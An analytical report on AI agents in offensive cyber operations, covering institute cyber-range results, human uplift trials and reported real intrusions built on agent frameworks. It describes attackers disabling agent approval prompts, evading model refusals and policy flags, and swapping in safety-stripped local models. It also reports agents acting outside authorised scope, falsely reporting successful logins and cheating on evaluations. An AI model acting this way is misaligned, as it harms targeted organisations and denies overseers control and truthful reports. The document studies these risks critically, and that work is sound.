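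The first complete run of The Last Ones came in April 2026. The AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table shows these alongside the December results for a third network, Zero Energy.

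| Results published | Model | Network | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
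| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Each had only ten attempts, so the difference between three successes and six could be chance. The difference between none and 12 out of 12 is too large to be chance, provided GPT-5.6 Sol had more than a handful of attempts.

Shorter tasks show the same trend. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of security tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The estimate assumed a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens, so higher token limits cannot explain the trend, but better scaffolds could have contributed.

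Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two of the OpenAI models on Irregular's own tests. The average success rate on long attack scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. On challenges that use real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level, 15% to 30% at medium and 17% to 39% at hard. Neither model solved any challenges at the highest level, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally badly at all three lower levels, so much of GPT-6 Astra's advantage was on the easier challenges.

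### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute spent five months designing and building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy followed many defensive best practices and had no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

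GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to complete the range, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), so that run does not count as a failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

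The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model against a defended company. These conditions matter less for the comparison between models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages and still failed.

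The institute believes the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can, without human help, attack many hardened real-world systems through previously unknown flaws. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

The abstract of the technical report, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), names three models but doesn't say which scaffold they used. The institute has its own open-source testing framework, Inspect, released in April 2024, which supports tool use and long exchanges with a model. Inspect is the most likely basis for the agents, but this is an inference from the institute's usual tools. If all three models ran in the same scaffold, the whole gap between no successes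 and complete success is due to differences between the models.

In November 2024, the AI Security Institute announced a bounty for agent scaffolds that would help it assess dangerous capabilities, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. According to the same list, in July 2026 the institute found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Models sometimes reach a goal in a way the testers did not intend to measure, so a count of successes is reliable only if someone has checked how the model achieved them.

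### Do stronger models make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary?

Changing the model generally produced the largest gaps in these experiments. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 87 points in a LangChain scaffold in 2024, and the Astra models solved every completed run on a network that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved. Changing the scaffold mostly made a smaller difference on puzzles, from 5.5 points between D-CIPHER and EnIGMA to about 33 points for Palisade's GPT-4o. Project Naptime was an exception, with gains of 52 and 95 points on tests where the starting scores were low.

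One plausible reason stronger models need less help is that they can write missing tools themselves, so they depend less on a developer having prepared them in advance. Constantin reports that on Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute sees growing cyber skill as largely a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. If so, a better general model improves agents in every scaffold, including simple ones that a developer can write in an afternoon.

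However, easy tests can make scaffolds look less important than they are. Once an agent solves 95% of the puzzles, a new scaffold can add at most five percentage points. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* warns that CTF puzzles may be close to this limit and calls for tests with active defenders. The newest models have reached the limit on Zero Energy, where both Astra models have perfect scores. GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long as its successor, though, and a better scaffold might likewise save time and money without changing the success rate. On tests that models still mostly fail, such as Irregular's hard challenges, a better scaffold could also add successes.

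Active defenders are another reason the scaffold could matter again. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested leading AI systems on several open simulated networks. It found that results varied greatly between runs and that agents struggled with long chains of action after the first break-in. The agents also left warning signs under defensive pressure. The Astra models may have overcome the problem with long chains, but tests on an undefended network cannot show whether they would avoid detection.

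A 15-hour run still depends on the basic parts of a scaffold (the loop, saved state and a way to shorten the history), so "unnecessary" is also too strong a word for them. The evidence tentatively suggests that strong models reduce the value of elaborate additions to these parts. A direct test would run several generations of model in both a plain scaffold and an elaborate one, on tasks hard enough for all of them to fail sometimes. If the second claim is right, the performance gap between the scaffolds should shrink with each generation.

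The balance may be different for people who use open-weight models, which trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in the AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests. On The Last Ones, the open-weight GLM-5.2 reached about the level of Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder. The institute had not tuned the open models for its tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also cautioned against using the narrower gap to predict whether future open models would match the more recent jumps in closed ones.

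Wei and colleagues' experiment suggests that inexpensive changes can recover part of such a shortfall. Low prices also make many attempts affordable. A 100-million-token run on one of the institute's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, though many of them would be wasted on a target that reacts to the first failed attempt.

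In these experiments, only the agent that Fang and colleagues built is known to have used LangChain, AutoGPT or CrewAI. The researchers chose its targets, prepared its tools and judged its results, so the experiment does not show what a beginner could have done with LangChain.

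## Experiments with people of different skill

An agent that does well when researchers run it may be of little use to a beginner, who has to set it up, tell it what to do and judge whether it has succeeded. Benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how much a model helps beginners. Language models score highly on biology benchmarks, but in the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of novices with access to them completed a series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

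AI could help attackers by enabling novices to do what previously took an expert, by speeding up experts, or by doing an expert's work itself. In *Hacking with AI*, a report for the US think tank Atlantic Council, Hamin and Scott (2024) explain that more capable novices would probably mean more opportunistic crime, such as ransomware attacks on businesses. They say more capable experts are a greater worry for national security, because states employ them for espionage. An agent that can replace an expert could help either group, but it helps novices only if they can run it.

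### A trial that would isolate the framework

To measure these effects, researchers would recruit people of known skill and randomly assign them, within each skill level, to work with no AI, a chatbot, or an agent built on an open framework. Everyone would attack the same authorised test network for the same number of hours. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use agents may already be more skilled or motivated than people who don't.

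The chatbot and the agent would also have to use the same model. If $P$ is the share of novices in a group who complete the attack, the agent's total effect then splits into two parts:

$$P_{\text{agent}} - P_{\text{none}} = (P_{\text{chatbot}} - P_{\text{none}}) + (P_{\text{agent}} - P_{\text{chatbot}}).$$

The first part is what the model adds as an adviser, and the second is what the scaffold adds by letting the model act on its own. Measuring the effect of open release would require a fourth group using the same model in a closed commercial agent. If novices did as well with that agent as with the open framework, withdrawing the framework would make little difference to anyone who could get the commercial agent.

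Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 30% of novices succeed with the chatbot and 48% with the agent. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.48 \times 0.52)}{0.18^2} \approx 111 \text{ people.}$$

Three groups would require over 330 novices, before the researchers recruited any experts.

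The Atlantic Council, RAND and several university teams have each run studies that use part of this design. None isolates how much a framework, as opposed to the model inside it, adds to what a person can do.

### Novices with chatbots

Hamin and Scott's own experiment, from June 2023, was an early test of novices. Three of the four participants had never written code, and the fourth had three years of coding experience. Over a week they played two online games that teach basic penetration testing, using either ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) or Google Search at each level. ChatGPT helped the novices produce working code more quickly, but it also gave them false information that was hard for them to spot.

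A search engine is a sensible baseline, since any would-be attacker already has one. But four people are too few to estimate an effect, and GPT-3.5 is long outdated. The report also found no evidence that a language model could complete several stages of an attack without human help, but models have since done so on the AI Security Institute's ranges.

RAND ran a much larger trial for the institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people of different skill levels attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks. Half were randomly assigned to use leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as chatbots, and the other half had no AI.

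Hardly anyone in either group completed the two harder attacks. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither these speed estimates nor most of the completion estimates were statistically significant. With fewer than 80 people on each side, divided further by skill, the trial could easily have missed a real gain of 18 points. The result is therefore equally weak evidence for and against the claim that chatbots enabled novices.

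AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the models gave people some basic skills or the motivation to carry on, rather than helping equally at every step. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, so the trial measured the effect of the chatbots with their safeguards in place.

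### Novices and agents

In April 2026, RAND tried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, running two newer Claude models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Most human participants had failed in the eight hours they were given. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that required no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process stalled.

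RAND concludes that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. That seems likely for the challenges themselves, but RAND did not recruit novices to test it. The follow-up also changed both the model and the scaffold, so it cannot show which made the difference. In one run, a model built on progress that a different model had made on the same target. This saved time and money, and may have made the run look easier than a fresh attempt.

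A hacking contest at a US university gives some idea of how much users' own skill limits what they can do with a chatbot. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 contestants who had access to an AI assistant for 24 hours. Among those with little security knowledge but plenty of experience with AI, 64% achieved middling to high scores. Among those with neither, 85% solved one challenge or none. However, the study measured this "AI expertise" by how many security challenges a person had previously solved with AI, so it was partly a measure of security experience. The study also had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much the assistant helped anyone.

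The same team ran four agents on the contest's 17 challenges without human help. The best agent cost about $95 to run and scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. Tang and colleagues attribute many of the contestants' failures to vague requests and missing context, which an agent can avoid by directing its own work. If they are right, agents should help novices more than chatbots do, because a novice using an agent doesn't have to know what to ask. The study didn't test this, which would have required giving the agents to some of the contestants.

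*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes how a computer science student, one of the paper's two authors, used the open-source security framework Cybersecurity AI (CAI) on past contest challenges over almost a year. The student had never hacked before but had about six years' experience running and engineering computer systems. CAI made it easier for the student to get started, mainly by providing an overview and a structure to follow.

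Schachner and Wachter compared the student's results with those reported by 29 people who had attempted the same challenges, most of whom also used AI in some form. The study is about enabling a novice, but one motivated student's results cannot show what most beginners would achieve. The student also did not attempt comparable challenges using the same models without a framework, which would have given some indication of how much CAI itself contributed.

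### Experienced testers with an agent

The clearest effects come from people who already knew how to attack a network. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 penetration testers by experience, then randomly chose one person in each pair to have access to Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. The other worked without AI. Everyone had eight hours on an identical test network, with an outer zone that faced the internet and three internal networks behind it.

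| | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Testers with findings on an internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers who went outside the authorised scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

The tester with the agent did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. The 50-point gap in reaching an internal network has a 95% margin of error of roughly 26 points if we ignore the pairing, so the gain was probably substantial, though its size is uncertain. Model fees were only about $7.50 per person.

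All 40 participants had practical experience, and only one in each group was at the lowest of the four levels. The trial therefore measures how much faster skilled people worked, though some may also have gone further than extra time alone would have taken them. Because there was no chatbot group, the trial can't separate the model's contribution to the gain from Claude Code's.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once on its own. It scored 76, above the average for testers who had its help, but never reached an internal network. It kept working on a target that yielded many findings but no way into one. One tester whose agent had stalled on the same target moved it to another and reached an internal network. The human testers stepped in 1,131 times, or about 57 times each, most often to tell the agent what to do next. Human judgement therefore still added something the agent lacked on this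 network, whereas agents did well without it on the self-contained challenges in Tang and colleagues' contest. One unaided run is weak evidence, and a stronger model might not have needed the help.

The agent also created extra work. Reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings its users submitted, compared with about 19% from the other group. Agent users also took 505 actions outside the authorised scope, while the other group took 8. Acting outside that scope is a serious failing for a lawful tester. The limit doesn't apply to a criminal, who has no authorisation in the first place, but stray activity could make an intrusion easier to notice.

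It is unclear whether skilled or unskilled people gain more. RAND's estimates somewhat favoured novices. The training company Hack The Box reached the opposite conclusion after comparing human-only teams with teams using AI agents in a three-day contest. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 958 teams competed without agents and 120 with them, and that with agents, experienced teams were considerably more productive and less skilled teams did worse. Unless the organisers assigned the agents at random, the difference may partly reflect which teams chose to use them. RAND's participants also had chatbots rather than agents. A beginner might benefit from a chatbot's explanations but be unable to tell when an agent has gone wrong.

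### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes a test of whether an agent can replace an expert. Researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. They asked each professional to work for at least ten hours. They then gave several agents the same job, including ARTEMIS, a scaffold they had built.

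One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout, and the other combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and seriousness. The table gives the results for every agent that found anything and for the best and worst professionals.

| Place | Tester | Score | Findings submitted | Valid |
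|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 111.4 | 13 | 100% |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 95.2 | 11 | 82% |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 53.2 | 11 | 55% |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 38.6 | 7 | 57% |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 25.4 | 3 | 100% |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 7 | 57% |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 19.4 | 5 | 80% |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Of the existing scaffolds, OpenAI's coding agent Codex beat two professionals, and CyAgent, an earlier research scaffold, beat none. Three others recorded no findings, though not always because they lacked the ability.

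The three agents in the table that used GPT-5 scored from 19.4 to 53.2 on the network. But on a set of hacking puzzles, ARTEMIS and CyAgent scored nearly the same when both used GPT-5, at 48.6% and 45.9%. This suggests that puzzles can hide differences between scaffolds that matter on a large network. However, the network scores come from single runs, and the researchers were testing their own product. ARTEMIS also had far more time to search, because Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours.

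Every agent submitted false reports. Eight of the ten professionals submitted none, while nearly half of the findings from the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS were invalid. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that logins had succeeded when they had failed. An expert would probably notice such an error quickly, but a novice might not. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each at least once. Its main difficulty was knowing where to look, which is where a skilled user could help it most.

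The paper's abstract compares a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the professional's average salary. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched each agent throughout to keep the live network safe. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, which made the job easier for both humans and agents.

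The experiment shows that an agent could do much of an expert's work in late 2025. But specialists built and ran the agent, and no novice took part, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a beginner could have achieved the same results with ARTEMIS.

The researchers nevertheless released ARTEMIS as open source. They argue that defenders need affordable tools, because continuous human testing is too expensive and many organisations have no access to closed autonomous products. They also want other researchers to be able to reproduce the work and regulators to have evidence to act on. They consider the added risk of misuse minimal, since similar tools are already public and new ones are easy to build. However, ARTEMIS did far better than the public scaffolds they compared it with, which weakens the claim that similar tools are already public. The experiment also did not test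 how easily an attacker could have built something as good.

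## Reported attacks built on general-purpose agents

During 2026, investigators recovered logs, scripts and target lists from several people who had used agents to attack real organisations. Unlike researchers' experiments, which test what agents can do, these files show what attackers have chosen to use. Some are detailed enough to distinguish the agent's work from the person's.

### ChaosGPT

The first well-known attempt to give an open-source agent harmful goals was closer to a stunt than an attack. In April 2023, within weeks of AutoGPT's release, an anonymous user set up a copy called ChaosGPT, told it to destroy humanity, and let it run without approving each step. It searched the web for the most powerful weapons ever built, saved notes on a Soviet nuclear bomb, and tried to recruit a second AI agent, which refused. It also posted threats on Twitter.

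ChaosGPT achieved nothing beyond publicity. It found only public information and had no means of acting on it. AutoGPT gave it the same agent loop, web search and file storage that it would give a market research project. The episode is poor evidence about cyberattacks because nobody directed the agent at a network or gave it tools for breaking into one.

### An operator with Hermes Agent

On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacking campaign in which a Chinese-speaking operator ran a DeepSeek model through Hermes Agent, the open-source assistant from Nous Research. Hermes Agent gave the model a command line, let the operator send it instructions through the messaging app Telegram, and stored procedures for reuse. The model chose targets, assessed their weaknesses and wrote code.

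Unit 42 reconstructed the agent's work from a single session on 7 May. The agent began with one software product, found 84 installations on the internet, identified one as vulnerable and failed to break into it. It then surveyed ten families of products and moved on to one with far more users. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese systems in its search results and checked roughly 40. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the agent could not break into any of them, and the recovered log ends at that point.

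The operator had more success in separate campaigns run by hand with ordinary scanning scripts, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

Unit 42 lists both of the agent's attempts as failures and the three thefts as manual work, but news coverage has blurred this distinction. IANS Research's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) attributes the thefts to the attacker's "tooling" in a passage about automated attacks. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* reports three successes among more than 460 targets without mentioning that they were manual.

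The person and the agent went after different products, so comparing their results directly would be unfair. The 460 targets also cover both kinds of work, so they don't give a success rate for the agent alone. Still, the case is unusual because it shows the same attacker working with and without an agent, and all the confirmed damage came from the work without one.

Unit 42 draws more alarming conclusions. It argues that the agent failed by a narrow margin, since it would have compromised targets with weaker settings. That may be true, but finding vulnerable targets is a large part of an attacker's job, and the agent failed at it twice. Unit 42 also says that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes. The published numbers don't obviously support this. Checking 40 systems at ten minutes each would take a person less than seven hours, and an ordinary script could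 also do it in minutes. Researching ten product families would add time, but probably not hundreds of hours.

The case is even weaker as evidence about beginners, because the operator claimed to be a security researcher and maintained a tool that gathered news of software flaws from 17 sources. Hermes Agent may have saved the operator time, but it did not supply the skill behind the successful attacks. Unit 42 also found no instructions after the first one, so it cannot be certain how much of the session ran without guidance.

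Following an order sent through Telegram, the agent then made files available from the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder, exposing the operation's target lists, scripts and logs to anyone who looked. The operator had been careful elsewhere, deleting files after use, which suggests that delegating work to an agent can introduce mistakes the attacker would not have made.

The operator also tried commercial tools. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. The DeepSeek model ran on DeepSeek's own online service, so DeepSeek could in principle have closed an account too. Nous Research had no comparable control over a copy of Hermes Agent on someone else's server.

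### Hermes Agent in government networks

A campaign against Taiwan's government is stronger evidence that general-purpose agents can help an attacker. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that between 1 and 4 July 2026, agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took control of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. The operator combined Hermes Agent with OpenClaw and ran up to eight agents in parallel, each with its own target or technique, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*.

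Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack in August without blaming any state. The technical details, including the degree of autonomy, come only from Dream Security, a company that found about 1,400 files from the attackers' workspace. The term "autonomous" needs qualifying because, as Kevin Surace, head of the security company TokenCore, pointed out, people chose the targets, set the objectives and assembled the system. The attackers also added their own software for making decisions and coordinating the agents, which a beginner could not easily have done.

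Tenable found that the attackers used familiar methods but worked faster and did more at once. The frameworks therefore seem to have reduced the working time and coordination an attack requires, which are two of the four parts of the barrier to entry.

Tenable goes further and says the barrier has "collapsed", citing in part the comparable tooling built by the lone operator in Unit 42's case. But one operator's agents took control of 85 accounts, while the other's did not break into anything. If their tools were comparable, something else must explain the difference, such as the operators' skill, the model or the targets.

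In Thailand, an attacker used Hermes Agent after breaking into the Ministry of Finance. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) describes 585 files that the attacker left exposed on a server in July. The attacker had switched off the agent's approval prompts and used it to look for ways to gain greater control of ministry systems and to catalogue documents. Hunt.io and Diachenko do not know how the attacker first got in, and they found no evidence that any files left the network.

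They conclude that Hermes Agent largely drove the operation, and The Record reports that it appeared to have orchestrated much of it. The direct evidence is weaker than these accounts suggest. The five log files that record the agent's actions cover surveying, not entry or theft. Many of the other files are attack scripts that a person could have written and run without an agent. The agent clearly did some of the tedious work inside the network, but these files do not show that it made the intrusion possible.

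### Attacks with commercial agents

Attackers can use commercial agents instead of open frameworks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI performed 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The model sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

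Security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others criticized the report because Anthropic had published no technical traces that would let defenders check its account or search for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more cooperation from a model than everyone else did.

Tentler's objection is weaker now that investigators outside Anthropic have recovered logs of Claude Code carrying out intrusions, but the missing traces remain a problem. The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because a share of the actions does not measure how much the agent or the person contributed to the result. An agent can perform thousands of small actions while a person makes a handful of decisions, and a minute spent choosing whom to attack may matter more than a day of scanning.

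*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (OALABS, 2026) examines a low-skilled attacker's working directory, which the owner of a compromised server copied before removing the intruder. The directory held logs of more than 1,000 agent sessions, which documented breaches of at least 14 companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker mostly gave Claude Code vague instructions and let it research the targets, find weaknesses, write code and collect data. Across all the sessions, Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, and the attacker got past most of them.

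Among the reported cases, this is the best evidence that an agent can supply skill as well as time. OALABS judged the attacker's ability from his prompts and his carelessness, such as once asking Claude to improve a CV that carried his full name. But he was probably not a complete beginner, since he was working from someone else's compromised server and had a collection of other people's stolen Claude installations. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money. Claude estimated what the stolen data was worth, but profiting from it may take other skills and contacts.

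Both the model and the scaffold in this case were commercial products, so withdrawing every open framework would not have stopped the attacker. This fits RAND's finding that Claude Code could solve its test challenges from simple instructions. Other criminals seem to make the same choice. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that researchers at Cisco's Talos group found hackers of all skill levels using mostly closed models. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, explains in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that open models still take considerable expertise and computing power to run.

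### Systems that attackers assembled themselves

Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes an operator in Taiwan who built a system of 12 agents and used it to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the agents accessed systems or collected data at about ten of these organisations. In Thailand, the operator identified 489 potential targets at 45 institutions and took data from three universities.

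BOSSAI combined open-source penetration-testing platforms with long-established security programs, which were connected through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools (Lagonsin, 2026, *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*). Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to take part in attacks, so the operator used local models whose safety training had been removed. These models were less capable, and they missed targets and reported weaknesses that did not exist. In one of the operator's testing tools, more than half of the findings rated high or critical were false.

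The 12 agents couldn't communicate with one another, so the operator carried results between them by hand, often pasting one agent's report into another, even though CrewAI and LangChain provide free software for passing work between agents. Perhaps the operator didn't know how to add it, or perhaps it would have been of little use while so many of the reports were wrong.

Acronis presents BOSSAI as an example of how much one person can do with agents. But Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reports that investigators in Taiwan had identified three suspects and detained two over the sale of emergency patients' data to funeral homes. One suspect may have run the agents while the others only handled the sales, so Acronis could still be right about a "single operator". However, if the scheme needed partners to make money, the agents replaced fewer people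 than that phrase implies.

The second system, CARLIY0S, belonged to an established criminal group. Straiker's *CARLIY0S*, published in October 2026, says the group includes members of CyberCartel, who have attacked Latin American financial institutions for more than a decade. The group built the system on PentAGI, an open-source framework for automated penetration testing, and connected it to commercial models from the Claude, Grok and Kimi families. Straiker obtained a copy of a database with 4,493 stolen records, including 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers.

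Straiker's headline figure of more than 400 attacked banks and other financial institutions counts targets, and the number the group broke into cannot be inferred from the number of records. The case does show that experienced criminals found PentAGI, an open framework, useful enough to build on. It cannot show whether PentAGI lowers the barrier for newcomers, because the group had been robbing banks long before it had agents.

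JadePuffer is an extortion campaign that the cloud security company Sysdig uncovered in 2026. Sysdig says one person used agents to automate most of it, from writing attack code to stealing data and negotiating with the victim. At one point an agent corrected a failed step within 31 seconds. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same.

However, Walton noticed that the agent may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom and that it failed to encrypt the victim's data in a way that allowed recovery. If so, the attacker might never have received a payment, and the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. The agent did a good deal of damage quickly, but a novice would have struggled to notice such errors.

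The agent tool in the JadePuffer case was the victim's software, Langflow, which the attacker used to get in. Langflow is an open-source program for building AI workflows that began as a visual interface for LangChain.

### LangChain, AutoGPT and CrewAI in the record

None of these eight cases is a confirmed attack with LangChain, AutoGPT or CrewAI.

| Case | Agent software the attacker used | Reported outcome |
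|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's operator | Hermes Agent | Agent's attempts failed; manual work reached 3 organisations and 11 other systems |
| Taiwan's government | Hermes Agent and OpenClaw | 85 accounts taken over, more than 2,564 records copied |
| Thailand's finance ministry | Hermes Agent | Survey of systems already breached; no evidence of theft |
| Anthropic's 2025 espionage case | Claude Code | A few successes among about 30 targets |
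| The 14 companies | Claude Code, some Codex | At least 14 breaches, no confirmed profit |
| BOSSAI | Open-source penetration-testing platforms | About 10 organisations reached |
| CARLIY0S | PentAGI | 4,493 stolen records |
| JadePuffer | Unclear | Data stolen, ransom scheme possibly unworkable |

BOSSAI is the most likely exception, because Acronis' summary does not name the penetration-testing platforms. More generally, investigators tend to name the model and the finished tool rather than every library underneath, so LangChain could have been present but gone unnoticed. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the Taiwanese and Thai government cases under Hermes Agent, but its entries can only be as detailed as the reports behind them.

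CARLIY0S is indirectly linked to LangChain through PentAGI. In 2025 PentAGI's published code relied on a modified copy of LangChainGo, an independent version of LangChain for the Go programming language. CARLIY0S may therefore contain code that follows LangChain's design. PentAGI used LangChainGo largely for routine work such as exchanging messages with models from different makers. Its developers could have written this code themselves or chosen another library, so it is hard to argue that LangChain's release made PentAGI possible. AutoGPT and CrewAI are written in Python and would not have fitted into a Go program in the same way.

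Attackers may have chosen these agents because they need little setup. Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and Claude Code are ready to use once installed, and PentAGI comes with its security tools already connected. An attacker who wants to act quickly has little reason to start from a kit such as LangChain or CrewAI.

### Who gets seen, and who does the reporting

Most of these cases came to light because an attacker or an agent made a mistake. Unit 42, Acronis, and Hunt.io and Diachenko all analyzed material from attackers' servers, and OALABS analyzed a directory that the attacker had left on someone else's machine. Cisco Talos likewise says it has its collection of prompt logs because "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts."

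This skews the picture considerably. Let $q$ be the share of attackers who are careless, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the chances that investigators recover the files of a careless and a careful attacker. The share of careless attackers among the recovered cases is then

$$\frac{q\,s_1}{q\,s_1 + (1-q)\,s_2}.$$

If only 30% of attackers are careless, but investigators recover files from 20% of careless attackers and 1% of careful ones, then careless attackers make up $0.06/(0.06+0.007)$, or about 90%, of the known cases. These numbers are invented, but any large gap between the two recovery rates has a similar effect. The basic errors in so many reports may therefore be typical of attackers who get caught, rather than of all attackers who use agents.

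The same problem affects comparisons between open and commercial agents. Anthropic can monitor its own customers but not people who run other companies' models. The logs in the Talos study came from programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so a finding that hackers mostly use closed models may partly reflect which logs the researchers had. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home and doesn't expose the server to the internet leaves no record with any AI company.

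Many of the investigators, including Palo Alto Networks, Tenable, Acronis and Straiker, also sell protection against the kind of threat they describe, and Unit 42's report lists products that would help. This commercial interest is a reason to distrust their forecasts more than their logs. Several of their admissions run against that interest and deserve extra weight. Acronis devotes part of its summary to refusals, errors and missed opportunities. Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat research, told IT Brew that "most of the AI attacks we're seeing are not very successful."

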